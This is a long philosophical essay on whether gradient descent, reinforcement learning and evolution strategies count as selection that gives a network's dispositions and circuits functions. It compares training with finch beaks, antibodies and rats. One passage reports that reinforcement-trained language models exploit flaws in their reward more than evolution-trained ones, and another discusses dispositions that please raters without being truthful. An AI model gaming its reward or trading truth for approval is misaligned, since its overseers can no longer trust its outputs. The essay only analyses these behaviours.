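
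One model's dispositions to answer the same prompt in different ways seem to be of the same type, at least as much as a rat's dispositions to press a lever and to groom. It is less clear how many dispositions there are. "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" might express one disposition or two, and Garson can't let the choice depend on our interests. Alice and Bob are easier to count, because changing the label on the training questions changes which one wins.

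These dispositions also affect one another's prospects, since Sydney becomes less likely as Canberra becomes more likely. The difficult part of the definition is the common resource. Probability is an obvious candidate, but its fixed total of 1 isn't enough to show that the answers use a common resource, even though whatever one answer gains the others must lose. The shares of Lewontin's two strains also add up to 1, and neither strain takes anything from the other.

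A better candidate is the opportunity to answer. The model writes only one answer at a time, so naming Sydney uses up a chance to name Canberra. If five answers in a group of ten name Sydney, only five are left for everything else. This matters because a disposition has to produce an answer before that answer can earn a reward. An answer with a probability of 5% has about a 60% chance of not appearing in a group of ten, and if it doesn't appear, its merits don't affect the update. Lewontin's bacteria face no such limit, since one cell can divide without using up another's chance to divide.

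So we can reasonably say that the dispositions compete for probability, as long as we mean that they compete for places in a group of answers, much as the rat's behaviours compete for its time. Anyone who thinks the example of room in a sheltered hollow shows that the definition is too generous will object to these places for the same reason, but the model's case is no worse than the rat's.

The losing policies may survive training. In the simplified model that Barzdukas and colleagues analysed, the probability of a losing policy approaches zero without reaching it. They also suggest that training may change which policy the model expresses without changing the policies themselves, in which case Bob may still be somewhere in the weights. On a strict reading of "retention", Bob would then have lasted as long as Alice. But the competition was between dispositions to answer a question as Alice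 or as Bob, and after training the model almost never answers as Bob. Garson accepts that a behaviour can lose by becoming less frequent, since he counts differential reinforcement in trial and error as selection.

If this is right, reinforcement learning on sampled answers can give a model's dispositions direct functions. It doesn't follow that the internal states producing those answers have direct functions too. As with the rat, the behaviours may compete even if the connections that produce them do not.

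### Functions tied to the world

A direct function might still be modest. If a model names Canberra because that answer brought rewards, its function could be to state a fact about Australia, or only to produce text that scores well. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that training can give a model's internal states functions that concern the world. These states are vectors, or long lists of numbers, and the problem in the title is how they could refer to anything without a human to interpret them.

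Their answer is a form of teleosemantics. A state refers to something in the world if it carries information about that thing and has the function of doing so. The first requirement is easier to meet, because people who dealt with the world wrote the model's training text. Like the model, most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but our thoughts about it are still about uranium. The function has to come from a history of selection or learning.

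Their main argument concerns preference tuning, the stage in which a model learns to give answers that people prefer. They imagine judges who rank pairs of answers solely by how truthful they are. Training then makes the more truthful answer in each pair more likely and the less truthful one less likely. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that this training selects internal states that help the model produce truthful answers by tracking the facts. Such a state has the function of tracking those facts even when it fails to do so, so the model can make mistakes and still have states that are about the world.

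This argument moves quickly from selection among answers to selection among internal states. Suppose that "Canberra" comes from a state that registers which city is the capital, while "Sydney" comes from one that registers which city is the most famous. Rewarding "Canberra" may then strengthen the first state's influence relative to the second's. But if both answers come from the same state and differ only in how the network later uses it, rewarding one answer doesn't select that state over any other. A judge who sees only the answers can't distinguish these two cases.

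There is a further difficulty if, as Fagerberg and Garson hold, a trait's function is its most immediate selected effect. An internal state might then have only the function of making the word "Canberra" more likely, though giving a true answer could still be a function of the model as a whole. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, which is to predict tokens, from ultimate functions such as describing the world accurately.

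Coelho Mollo and Millière are more cautious about their argument from pretraining. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a network can predict text more efficiently by keeping track of the situation than by memorising sentences. Their best example is Othello-GPT, a network trained only on move records from the board game Othello. Researchers found that its internal states encode whether each square is empty or holds the current player's or the opponent's piece. When they altered these states so that a piece appeared to change sides, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board. Coelho Mollo and Millière think pretraining creates such functions only in limited domains, since few subjects have rules as clear as those of a board game.

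The experiment on Othello-GPT is good evidence that the network uses its record of the board, but weaker evidence that training selected that record over a rival. Tracking the board would be more efficient than memorising games, but if selection requires rivals, an advantage over a merely possible alternative isn't enough. We would need evidence that both strategies were once present in the network and that tracking displaced memorising because it predicted moves better. In preference tuning, by contrast, the preferred and rejected answers are both present from the start.

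In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod objects to the argument from preference tuning. He thinks it would be odd if a relatively minor stage of training decided whether a model's words are about anything, given that the model's impressive abilities come from pretraining. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that whether a system is impressive is a separate question from whether its states are about anything. Simple animals have states that are about the world, and a system could produce impressive text without having any such states. This reply seems right, because a trait's function depends on which of its effects explain why it is there, and a small part of a thing's history can contain that explanation.

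They also come close to addressing the timescale objection directly. They imagine an untrained network that, by coincidence, has exactly the same weights as a trained one. On their view, it would have no functions, like Millikan's accidental double, because it lacks the right kind of history. But they add that if someone then trained it further, "even a brief learning history" would begin to give it functions.

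### Cojocariu's objection

Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, accepts that training involves genuine selection, but asks what it selects for. Cojocariu argues that teleosemantics gained its credibility from animals such as the frog. A frog that strikes at shadows instead of flies goes hungry, so its success depends directly on the world. A language model succeeds by producing suitable text. The people who rate its answers may care about facts, but they judge sentences, and the model receives only a number. On this account, the model is connected with the world only through the raters.

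Cojocariu illustrates this with settlers who take a language model to Mars. The settlers soon use words like "outside" and "heavy" differently, because going outside without protection would kill them and everything weighs less. The model keeps generating advice to step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on the settlers' writing, so it seems to track what people write about a world rather than the world itself.

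But an antibody doesn't change when the virus does, and it still has the function of binding the old form. Similarly, if training had given a model's states functions that concern Earth, we would expect the model to give Martian settlers advice suited to Earth. The example shows that the model can't correct itself without new training, but not that its states were only ever about text.

The fact that selection passes through a rater isn't decisive either. Helper T cells support B cells that bind an antigen, and binding it is still the function of the B cells' receptors. Likewise, if raters check the facts and approve of an answer because it is true, its truth helps explain why the model now gives similar answers.

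Cojocariu's objection is much stronger when the answers raters approve of are not the true ones. If the raters believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, they will reward "Sydney", and the resulting disposition will have the function of matching their belief. The training method in *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) has no correct answers to refer to, so it uses a majority vote among the model's own answers to decide which to favour. An answer wins because it agrees with the others, whether or not it is true. Whether a model's states have functions that concern the world may therefore depend on the reward. A reward based on whether a program written by the model worked would be less open to Cojocariu's objection than one based on whether raters liked how the program looked.

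Like drug taking, a disposition that pleases raters without being truthful might also have two conflicting functions. If the model's makers built the reward to produce truthful answers, the disposition may inherit the function of being truthful, and fail at it, while succeeding at its direct function of winning approval. Grzankowski and colleagues emphasise the role of the makers' purposes. They think further training can turn a token predictor into something that answers questions, just as Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its manufacturer started to refine it as one.

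Cojocariu also gives a more general reason to deny that the model's states are about the world. On this view, only an organism that has encountered things and has something at stake can connect words with them, and adding a camera to the model would not help. This objection goes beyond the complaint that training selects for the wrong effect. DeWitt's experiment with the harmless chicken protein showed that selection can create a function even when the organism has nothing to gain from it. Meaning may require more than a function, but that would be a reason to doubt teleosemantics rather than to doubt that training creates functions.

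Cojocariu's argument also doesn't depend on how long training lasts, since longer training would still select for producing suitable sentences. Even if training works as Cojocariu describes, the model's dispositions could have the function of producing those sentences.

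## A network trained by gradient descent and by random mutation

When a language model learns from rewards, its answers can compete with one another, but pretraining on a fixed text involves no such competition. We can also train a network by changing its weights at random and keeping the changes that help, which looks much more like natural selection than gradient descent does. Since the two methods can produce almost the same network, one could argue that if one of them creates functions, the other does too.

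The difference is easiest to see with a single weight, *w*. Let the error be (*w* − 3)², so the best value is 3, and let the weight start at 0, where the error is 9. The slope there is 2 × (0 − 3) = −6. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent moves the weight to

0 − (0.1 × −6) = 0.6,

and the error falls to 5.76.

To train the same weight by mutation, the program adds a random number from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. It keeps the new weight if the error falls and otherwise restores the old one. About half the mutations are positive, with an average of about 0.08, and practically all of those reduce the error. The program undoes the negative ones, so the weight rises by an average of about 0.04 per attempt. Mutation moves the weight in the same direction as gradient descent, but it takes about 15 attempts to move it as far.

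Suppose a mutation changes the weight from 0 to 0.07. The network runs with the new weight, which is kept because the network's error is lower than it was at 0. Gradient descent moves the weight from 0 to 0.6 without first running the network at 0.6. It runs the network only at 0 and calculates how a slight increase in the weight would change the error.

### When the averages agree

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved that the agreement in direction holds for networks of any size. Suppose the program mutates all the weights at once and keeps only mutations that don't raise the error. If the mutations are small, then

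average change in a weight = −(σ ÷ √(2π)) × (its slope ÷ length of the gradient).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the mutations, and the gradient is the list of all the slopes. Its length is the square root of the sum of their squares. With one weight, the last factor is the sign of the slope, so the average change is 0.1 ÷ 2.51, or about 0.04.

The result is exact only as the mutations shrink to zero, but it held approximately for small, finite mutations. Whitelam and colleagues trained a network with 90 weights to reproduce a sine wave. Single mutation runs fluctuated around the path of gradient descent, while the average of 1,000 runs stayed close to it, apart from some discrepancy in the largest weights. In a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 weights, averaging the mutation runs gave essentially the same network as gradient descent. When the mutations were much larger, mutation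 no longer matched gradient descent.

The proof needs only one network receiving one mutation at a time, not a population. A more biological version gives a similar result. Suppose a network has two offspring with small random mutations, and the better one is more likely to become the next parent. The average move again follows the slope, because mutations in the helpful direction are selected more often. This also works in a larger population if each mutation either spreads to every member or dies out before the next one arises. In *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023) found that algorithms based on a model of natural evolution are equivalent to stochastic gradient descent in a limiting case. Real evolution is messier, since environments change and species split.

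The two methods can move the weights in the same direction but by different amounts. Under the strict rule of keeping only improvements, the average step barely depends on how steep the slope is, as the one-weight example shows.

| Weight | Slope | Step by gradient descent | Average step by mutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.6 | 0.040 |
| 2 | −2 | 0.2 | 0.040 |
| 2.9 | −0.2 | 0.02 | 0.035 |

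Gradient descent slows as the weight approaches 3, but mutation keeps nearly the same pace until the weight is so close to 3 that some positive mutations overshoot it.

Whitelam and colleagues get a closer match by letting the program keep a harmful mutation with probability e^(−β × rise in error), where a larger β means stricter selection. The average change in a weight is then −(βσ² ÷ 2) × its slope, which is proportional to the slope, as in gradient descent. This approximation holds only when selection is weak. With β = 1 and σ = 0.01, the average move from 0 is about 0.0003. A harmful mutation of typical size raises the error by about 0.06, and the program keeps it 94% of the time. So the version of the program that best approximates plain gradient descent keeps harmful mutations almost as often as helpful ones in any one round.

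The two methods also differ in their random variation. In practice, gradient descent computes its slopes from a small batch of examples, so its steps vary by chance too. If two weights both respond to the word "Paris", a batch that often mentions Paris will tend to move them together, whereas random mutations would change them independently.

### Whether a matching average is enough

On the selected-effects theory, functions depend on what actually happened, so a network can't get them just by having the weights that mutation would have given it. A match on average is even weaker evidence, since the average of 1,000 runs may not match the history of any one of them.

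Suppose an engineer calculates that biting flies would have led to selection for stripes in a herd of plain horses, and edits the embryos so that the foals have the stripes selection would have produced. No earlier stripes in that herd deterred any flies, so if the foals' stripes are for deterring flies, it is because the engineer intended them to be.

The mathematics also applies to things that clearly have no functions. Whitelam and colleagues adapted their proof from a result about physical particles. The equation that describes a network's weights under mutation also describes a particle that moves randomly while a force pushes it towards lower energy. The particle's position does not have the function of lowering its energy, and the particle does not malfunction if something knocks it to a higher energy. Matching equations are therefore not enough to give something a function.

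But actual effects influence gradient descent more than they influence the engineer. The slope for a connection depends on the signal it carried when the network ran. If it carried no signal, the slope is zero and the update doesn't change its weight. So gradient descent responds to what the old weight was doing, even though it doesn't try out the new one.

Mutation also has a weakness, because the program keeps or rejects a whole set of changes together. Suppose 100 weights matter equally and the program mutates all of them slightly. In a typical mutation that it keeps, about 53 changes help and 47 do harm. The harmful changes survive only because they came with the helpful ones, like the heaviness of the polar bear's coat. The program needs many rounds to sort them out. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to its own slope, so it separates the effects of different weights much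 better than mutation does, even though it tries no rivals.

### A law that covers both methods

The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank has put natural selection and gradient descent into a single equation. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes it as

change = metric × force + bias + noise.

The force is usually the slope of performance, so it points towards improvement. The metric sets how much change a given force produces. Bias covers other systematic changes, such as momentum, where an update continues partly in the direction of earlier ones. In the one-weight example, gradient descent has a force of 6, a metric of 0.1, and no bias or noise, so the weight changes by 0.6.

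For a population, the metric is the variance among its members. Suppose half the members have a weight of −0.1 and half have 0.1, with relative fitnesses of 0.8 and 1.2. The average weight rises from 0 to 0.02. The variance is 0.01 and the force, the rise in fitness per unit of weight, is 2, so metric times force is again 0.02.

Frank derives this from the Price equation, which Borgstede and Eggert used for animal learning. If all the weights in a population were identical, the metric would be zero and selection could not change them, just as it could not change the behaviour of a rat that always acted the same way. Gradient descent has only one value of the weight at a time, but the weight still moves by 0.6 because the programmer chose a metric of 0.1 instead of measuring it in a population. The equation has the same form in both cases, but the metric describes differences among existing,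 competing weights only in the population.

Frank treats a population and a single set of weights as two interpretations of the same mathematics, and calls the law "simply a notational partition of change into specific parts". The law helps compare training methods and shows, for example, why momentum fits naturally beside the other terms. But someone who thinks functions require rivals can accept all of this and still deny that gradient descent creates functions.

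### Language models trained by evolution strategies

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained language models with up to eight billion weights by making random changes to all the weights, without computing gradients. Researchers had long assumed that this method would be far too inefficient for large models.

In each round, the program makes 30 altered copies of the model by adding random noise to its weights. Every copy answers the questions and receives a score. The copies always choose their most probable next token, so differences in score come from their weights, not from random sampling. The program then averages the 30 sets of noise, weighting each according to how far its copy scored above or below the group's average, and adds a fraction of the result to the original model's weights.

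The main test was a number puzzle called Countdown. Given 100, 50, 6 and 3, for instance, the model has to make 950, which it can do with 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. A Qwen model with three billion weights solved 10% of the puzzles before training, 32.5% after GRPO with groups of 30 answers, and 60.5% after the evolution strategy. The evolution strategy did best on all seven models, even though Qiu and colleagues tuned the reinforcement learning methods separately for each model and used the same settings for evolution throughout.

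They also report that the evolution strategy was less likely to exploit flaws in the reward. They suggest this is because it improves the average score of many models with similar weights, which is harder to do with a trick that works only for one exact set of weights. The theorems about tiny mutations don't capture this practical difference between training methods.

The altered copies actually compete with each other, unlike the possible steps of gradient descent. The program runs each copy and compares its score with the group's average, so each score affects how much the others count. But no copy survives. To save memory, the program adds the noise to a model, tests it, and then subtracts the same noise.

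Suppose two copies of the one-weight network have weights of −0.1 and 0.1, which give errors of 9.61 and 8.41. If the program moves the weight 0.04 from 0 toward the better copy, the new weight is 0.04, which neither copy had. The worse copy influences this result as much as the better one, because the program moves the weight away from the noise added to the worse copy.

This makes it hard to say that the better copy was retained. We could instead treat the new model as the offspring of all 30 copies, inheriting a blend of their features. Higher-scoring parents contribute more, which is something like differential reproduction. A change in the weights that helped solve puzzles then persists in later models, in diluted form, because it helped. Biology has no exact equivalent of a parent whose offspring inherits the opposite of its features, but the selected-effects theory doesn't obviously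 rule that out. Training by evolution strategies therefore has a better claim to be selection among whole models than gradient descent does, though a weaker claim than simple mutation, which keeps a successful variant intact.

### Selection or construction

Gradient descent might still involve selection among a network's parts. A commenter on the online essay *Optimisation* doubts that gradient descent is selection, because it has no pool of candidates and neither accepts nor rejects anything. Another replies that it selects among all the small steps it could take. That doesn't help explain functions, because a step never taken has no effects and Garson's theory requires rivals that exist. A network's connections do exist, so they are better candidates for those rivals.

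Nobody seems to have applied Garson's distinction between neural selection and neural construction to gradient descent, so the argument here is new. In Hebb's rule, which Garson counts as construction, a connection grows because it is active, whether or not its activity does any good. Gradient descent strengthens a connection only if strengthening it would reduce the error. That makes it unlike the leak in Boorse's hose. But for selection, Garson also requires connections to affect one another's prospects.

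Under gradient descent, the growth of one connection often limits the growth of another. Suppose a network adds two signals, one of strength 2 through connection A and one of strength 1 through connection B. Its output is 2A + B, where A and B are the connections' weights. The target is 3, and both weights start at 0. The slopes of the squared error are −12 for A and −6 for B, so one update with a step size of 0.1 raises A to 1.2 and B to 0.6. The output is then exactly 3, and both weights stop growing. Without A, B would have kept growing toward 3.

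A has stopped B's growth by correcting the error that B needed to grow. We could therefore treat uncorrected error as a resource the two connections share, since each needs it to grow and whatever one corrects is no longer available to the other. Treating error this way doesn't count every change in a network as selection, which was Crick's fear about theories of synapses, because A and B wouldn't affect each other if they fed separate outputs with separate targets.

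A outgrew B, but B still has a weight of 0.6, so A hasn't outlasted B on a strict reading of "retention". Gradient descent in this example is growth that responds to error, with competition over how much each connection grows. This differs from both the selection Garson describes and the construction he contrasts with it.

Connections can be eliminated if the program also shrinks every weight slightly at each update, a common practice called weight decay. If each update removes 1% of a weight, a useless connection's weight would fall from 3 to about 0.02 after 500 updates. The weight in the first example would settle at about 2.86, where the pull of the error balances the decay. If another part of the network then began to correct the whole error, nothing would offset the decay, and this weight would also shrink to about 0.02. A connection would last only while there was error for it to correct,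 and another part of the network could eliminate it by correcting the error first. This is similar to the growth-factor hypothesis about axons in the visual cortex.

A marble rolling into a bowl doesn't fit this description. Moving east uses up some of the marble's height, leaving less to drive it north, but its two coordinates aren't individuals that could last or disappear separately. Connections are, since the network can lose one and keep the rest. Whether error is really a resource or only resembles one is a harder question, and Garson's definition leaves it as unclear as whether the room in a sheltered hollow is a resource.

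### Rivals inside a network

Experiments are needed to determine whether one part of a network ever drives out another. The best evidence comes from small networks that researchers understand in detail.

Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, studied networks that learn to add numbers the way we add hours on a clock. On a clock with 59 numbers, 40 + 30 is 11. A network can solve such sums by arranging the numbers around a circle and adding angles. There are 29 possible circles, each with the numbers in a different order, such as 0, 1, 2 or 0, 5, 10. A network's random starting weights contain a faint trace of every circle, but typically only three to five circles remain after training.

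Circles that were stronger at the start survived more often. Across ten sets of starting weights for the numbers, with 50 training runs each, the correlation between initial strength and survival was 0.85. When the researchers altered one circle before training, it nearly always survived if they made it much stronger than the rest, and rarely if they made it much weaker. Circles that grew faster, or shrank more slowly, in the first few updates also survived more often. More circles survived when the network could use more numbers to represent each integer, much as a larger territory can support more species.

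This is differential retention, and the researchers themselves compare it to ecology. But a head start doesn't give a circle a function. One circle may have beaten another only because chance made it stronger at first, just as the more common of two equally good answers wins under the plain gradient. A defender of functions could answer that a stronger circle already contributes more to the network's sums, so its effect on the error helps explain why it grew. That seems plausible, but the correlation with initial strength doesn't establish it.

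The experiments also provide only indirect evidence that circles harm one another. Ding and colleagues fitted equations in which each circle's growth depends on the strength of the others, and found both competing and cooperating pairs. They also removed circles from trained networks. One circle alone could not do the sums, two made substantial errors, and three made almost none, so the surviving circles depended on one another. A more direct test would be to remove a likely winner before training and see whether a circle that usually dies now survives. Neuroscientists made a similar comparison when they closed both of a kitten's eyes instead of one.

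In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 512 hidden units to add on a clock with 23 numbers, which allows 11 circles, or frequencies. Each unit began with a mixture of frequencies and ended with one, though all 11 were present somewhere in the network. They proved, under simplifying assumptions, that the frequency left in each unit is the one with the best combination of initial strength and alignment between the unit's incoming and outgoing weights, because it grows exponentially faster than the others.

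The paper describes this as competition, but one frequency can outgrow another without holding it back. Lewontin's faster strain of bacteria, for example, outgrew the slower one without affecting it. To show that the frequencies form a population in Garson's sense, we would need to know that a unit's losing frequencies would have grown more without the winner.

Sometimes one method replaces another. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes a network that first memorised the clock sums in its training data. It answered those perfectly but did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data it had learned the method with circles, and it then lost the parts that did the memorising. He and colleagues attribute the later stages partly to weight decay, which removes leftover weights. A natural explanation is that once the circle method corrected the error, nothing counteracted the decay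 of the memorised answers.

Both methods gave the right answers to the training sums, so accuracy on those sums can't explain why one replaced the other. The circles presumably replaced the other method because they gave the same answers with smaller weights. If so, producing right answers with small weights is a reasonable candidate for their function, which they acquired by displacing an actual rival. Evidence of such a rival was missing for Othello-GPT's record of the board.

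*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest case of two methods affecting each other. The researchers trained a small network, similar to a language model, on handwritten characters. In each problem, the network was given two labeled characters and had to label a third of the same kind as one of them. It could find the matching character in the problem and copy its label, or it could use what it had learned in training about which label went with that kind of character, and choose that label from the two shown.

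The researchers swapped the two labels to find out which method the network was using. A network that looked up the answer would change its answer to match the swap, while one that relied on memory would not. At first the network mostly looked up answers. Between about 3 million and 20 million training problems, it used both methods in changing proportions. By the end, it relied entirely on memory.

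Both methods used the same components in the network's second layer to copy a label into the answer, and these components hardly changed during the takeover. The change was in the first layer, where components that had linked each label with the preceding character stopped doing so. When the researchers froze the first layer partway through training, the balance between the methods stayed as it was at that point. The methods also helped each other, since looking up answers could develop quickly only because the slower method was already building the second layer they shared.

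These strategies fit Garson's 2024 definition better than single weights do. Both were present, they needed the same first-layer components for incompatible jobs, and one displaced the other. The outcome also depended on the task. When the third character was the exact same drawing as one of the first two, looking up the answer remained the main method. This suggests that which strategy prevailed depended partly on how well each served the task, as a rat's choice between a lever and a chain depends on which brings food.

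If that is right, gradient descent can act as selection on strategies within a network, and a winning strategy can have a direct function, but this doesn't mean that every weight has one. The shared components in the second layer served both strategies, so one strategy's takeover did not favour them over any alternative. All of this evidence comes from small networks with simple tasks, and Ding and colleagues caution that extending their analysis to more general models would take much more work.

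### Functions from training or from designers

Philosophers who assign functions to trained weights usually require less than this. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* proposes that the function of a configuration of weights is its role in reducing error during training. It argues that configurations that reduce error are more likely to last, as useful traits are in evolution. On this account, random mutation makes no important difference, because evolution and training both have something like a goal, and there are normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

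The paper is right that variation doesn't have to be random. Some mutations in antibody genes happen much more easily than others, and selection still acts on them. But the claim about lasting describes training by mutation better than it describes gradient descent. In the one-weight example, gradient descent replaces 0 with 0.6 and then 0.6 with 1.08, discarding each value, even one that improved on the value before it. Having something like a goal isn't enough for a function either, since a marble also reliably rolls to the bottom of its bowl. The proposal is stronger when we apply it to circuits that outlast other circuits.

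In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, the philosopher Fintan Mallory applies Millikan's theory to an older and simpler kind of network, which represents words as lists of numbers called embeddings. On Millikan's theory, what a representation is about depends on the system that uses it. Mallory argues that embeddings represent facts about the contexts in which words appear, and that they are also "pushmi-pullyu" representations, Millikan's term for those that both describe something and direct behaviour, as a bee's dance does. Facts about word contexts are more modest content than the facts about the world that Coelho Mollo and Millière hoped to find.

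Mallory also argues that changes from one embedding to another correspond to changes in what they represent. A Umeå University notice for a lecture on the same work says that teleosemantics has had some success with artificial networks, and cites Nicholas Shea's 2018 work. In Shea's theory, both natural selection and learning from feedback can ground functions. Someone who accepts this could attribute functions to trained networks without first finding rivals inside them.

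The Umeå lecture also discussed how far designers' intentions fix the functions of artefacts. If they do fix them, a network's weights could have functions even if gradient descent isn't selection. People build a training program to find weights that reduce the error on whatever data they give it. A weight of 3 could inherit the function of producing the right output from the program built to find that weight, much as the new colour of Millikan's chameleon inherits its function. This would be a derived function, and it would require neither rivals nor a particular kind of update.

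This explanation works for any training method, including one that finds the best weights by solving an equation in a single step. It also explains why the stripes on the engineer's foals might have the function of deterring flies. But it makes a network's functions depend on what its makers wanted, which can differ from what training favoured. Two companies might run identical training on identical text, one hoping for a truthful assistant and the other for a convincing imitation of human writers. The networks would have the same weights, but a fluent falsehood could be a failure in the first and a success in the second.

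The difference between the function a programmer intends and the function selection produces is clearest when the programmer makes a mistake. Suppose a programmer wants an output of 3 but types 30 as the target. Training by random mutation starts with a weight of 0 and keeps each variant that comes closer to the target than the one before, until the weight is about 30. The finished weight fails at the function the programmer intended, producing 3, but performs the function it was selected for, producing 30. If gradient descent had reached the same weight without selecting among rival variants, the weight would have only the function the programmer intended, and it would fail to perform it.

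## Whether years or rounds of selection matter, across the cases

DeepSeek pretrained the language model behind R1 on 14.8 trillion tokens in less than two months. With the batch sizes it used, that took roughly 240,000 updates of the weights. It then trained one version, R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning for 10,400 updates over about eight days. For each update, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. If each update counts as a round of selection, training fit many rounds into a short time. A species with a generation of 4.5 years would need almost 47,000 years to go through 10,400 generations.

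The number of updates can overstate how many rounds of selection a disposition went through, though. R1-Zero's training went through its set of questions only about 1.6 times, so most questions came up once or twice. A disposition to give a certain answer to one question could therefore affect the rewards in only one or two rounds. A general disposition, such as checking a calculation before answering, could affect them in thousands of updates. If functions require many rounds, R1-Zero's general habits might have functions while its answers to single questions do not.

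### One drought and the beaks of finches

The medium ground finch has a generation time of 4.5 years. The biologists Peter and Rosemary Grant have studied it since 1973 on Daphne Major, a small island in the Galápagos. In 1977 only 24 mm of rain fell there and the finches did not breed. According to the Open University's *Natural selection in Darwin's finches*, their number fell from about 1,400 to a few hundred in just over two years.

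The finches prefer small seeds, but these soon ran out. Grant and Grant (2006), in *Evolution of Character Displacement in Darwin's Finches*, report that large seeds rose from about 17% of the birds' diet early in 1977 to about 30% by June. Only birds with large beaks can crack the hard, woody case around these seeds, and survival depended largely on cracking it.

Stratton (2008), in *Case Studies in Evolutionary Ecology*, gives figures for 751 birds, of which 90 survived the drought. About 5% of birds with beaks less than 9 mm deep, measured from top to bottom, survived, compared with 23% of those with beaks of 10 to 10.9 mm and 36% of those with beaks of 11 to 11.9 mm. None of the five birds with deeper beaks survived, but five are too few to tell us much. The average depth was 9.31 mm before the drought and 9.84 mm among the survivors.

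To predict the next generation, biologists multiply this difference by the trait's heritability, which measures how far offspring resemble their parents:

change in the next generation = heritability × (average of survivors − average before selection).

With a heritability of 0.78, Stratton predicts an increase of 0.78 × 0.53 ≈ 0.41 mm, to an average of 9.72 mm. The offspring that hatched in 1978 averaged 9.70 mm.

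The drought was a single round of selection. Beaks must already have had the function of cracking seeds before it. The finches of 1978 had deeper beaks than those of 1976 because deeper beaks cracked large seeds. By Buller's strong theory, that one round is enough to make cracking large seeds a function of the extra depth.

Later events on the island show that the number of years can be a poor measure of the amount of selection. The review *Fluctuating selection* describes how heavy rain in 1983 favoured plants with small, soft seeds, and birds with smaller beaks did better for a time. By 2004 a larger species of finch had settled on the island and was eating the large seeds. In another drought, the medium ground finches with large beaks now died more often, and the next generation had much smaller beaks. Grant and Grant call this the strongest evolutionary change in 33 years of study. In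 *Unpredictable Evolution in a 30-Year Study of Darwin's Finches*, they found that selection acted on the birds' body size about once a generation over the first 30 years, and that in the medium ground finch it favoured increases and decreases equally often. When selection changes direction like this, a population can change less over thirty years than it does in one bad year.

The drought also separated survival from reproduction. No bird bred in 1977, so selection that year worked only through differences in survival. On Garson's theory, the drought could have given the survivors' deep beaks a function before any of these birds had reproduced. If functions require copying, none could have come from the drought until the chicks of 1978 hatched, although the deaths that produced the selection were already over.

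### The cases side by side

The table gives one example of each kind of selection. The antibody figures come from the worked example of a single lineage, and the training figures come from DeepSeek's models.

| Case | Duration | Rounds | Variants in a round | Copying or retention | Do gains accumulate? | Do variants compete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibodies | 3 days | 2 | 400 cells, then 48 | Copying | Yes | Yes, for help from T cells |
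| Finches in the drought | About a year | 1 | 751 birds | Retention, then copying | Yes, over generations | Yes, for seeds |
| Lever pressing | About an hour | One for each pellet | A few different acts | Disputed | Yes, if the experimenter rewards it in stages | Yes, for the rat's time |
| Synapses in the visual cortex | About a week | No clear number | Many synapses from two eyes | Retention | Possibly, if growth and loss alternate | Yes |
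| Reinforcement learning | About 8 days | 10,400 updates | 16 answers to each question | Retention of dispositions | Yes | Yes, for places in the group |
| Gradient descent in pretraining | Under 2 months | Roughly 240,000 updates, if they count as rounds | One set of weights | Replacement of weights, though some circuits last | Yes | Between some circuits, in small networks |

Antibodies are the clearest case of selection within a lifetime, and in this example the selection took three days and two rounds. Pretraining is the most doubtful case, but it lasted about twenty times as long and had over 100,000 times as many updates as the antibodies had rounds. A shorter history therefore can't be what makes it doubtful. The difference is in the number of variants and whether they compete.

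Lever pressing and synapses are harder to divide into rounds. For lever pressing, we can count each pellet as the end of a round, because it changes how likely the rat is to press again. Synapses grow and retract continuously, so any count of rounds would be arbitrary. This is a problem for a theory that requires a minimum number of rounds, since applying it to a kitten's visual cortex would require counting the rounds that occur in, for example, a week.

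The column on accumulation suggests that improvements can sometimes build on one another without reproduction. Bourrat thought they couldn't, and so found functions without reproduction uninteresting. A trained network, like a rock, doesn't reproduce, but each update starts from the weights the previous one produced. If reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to write out its working, its next answers will include different ways of doing so, and the reward can then favour the more accurate ones. The rat in Skinner's box can likewise learn to approach the lever before it learns to press it. Selection by retention can therefore build on its own results if what is retained keeps producing new variants.

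### Whether any theory sets a minimum

The main selected-effects theories don't specify how long selection has to last. *New challenges to the selected effects account of biological function* (Kingsbury 2023) quotes Millikan's and Neander's definitions, and neither includes a length of time. Garson's definition doesn't either.

In 1994, Peter Godfrey-Smith added a condition about how recent the selection was, rather than how long it lasted. On his modern history theory, a trait's function is the effect that explains why selection has maintained the trait in the recent past. Schwartz (1999), in *Proper Function and Recent Selection*, explains why this condition seemed necessary. Feathers may have spread at first because they kept animals warm, and bones may have begun as a way of storing phosphate. If the earliest selection determined a trait's function, we might have to say that wings have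 feathers for warmth and legs have bones for storage.

On Godfrey-Smith's theory, most of a trait's history is irrelevant to its function. Light-sensitive organs may have existed for half a billion years, but only the last part of that period determines the current function of eyes. If selection had only recently begun to favour eyes for seeing, their function would be the same. So someone who holds this theory can't deny that training creates functions on the grounds that it lacks a long history.

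Schwartz points out that Godfrey-Smith leaves "recent" undefined. Griffiths defines it as the time a useless trait would take to begin to regress. This definition limits how far back we may look for selection, but it doesn't require selection to have acted throughout the period. One drought could be enough if it fell within the period and explains why the trait is still common.

### A few dozen updates

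A company might fine-tune a finished model with only 30 updates. Even if a function requires no minimum amount of selection, it may seem strange that so little training could create a function as real as the heart's.

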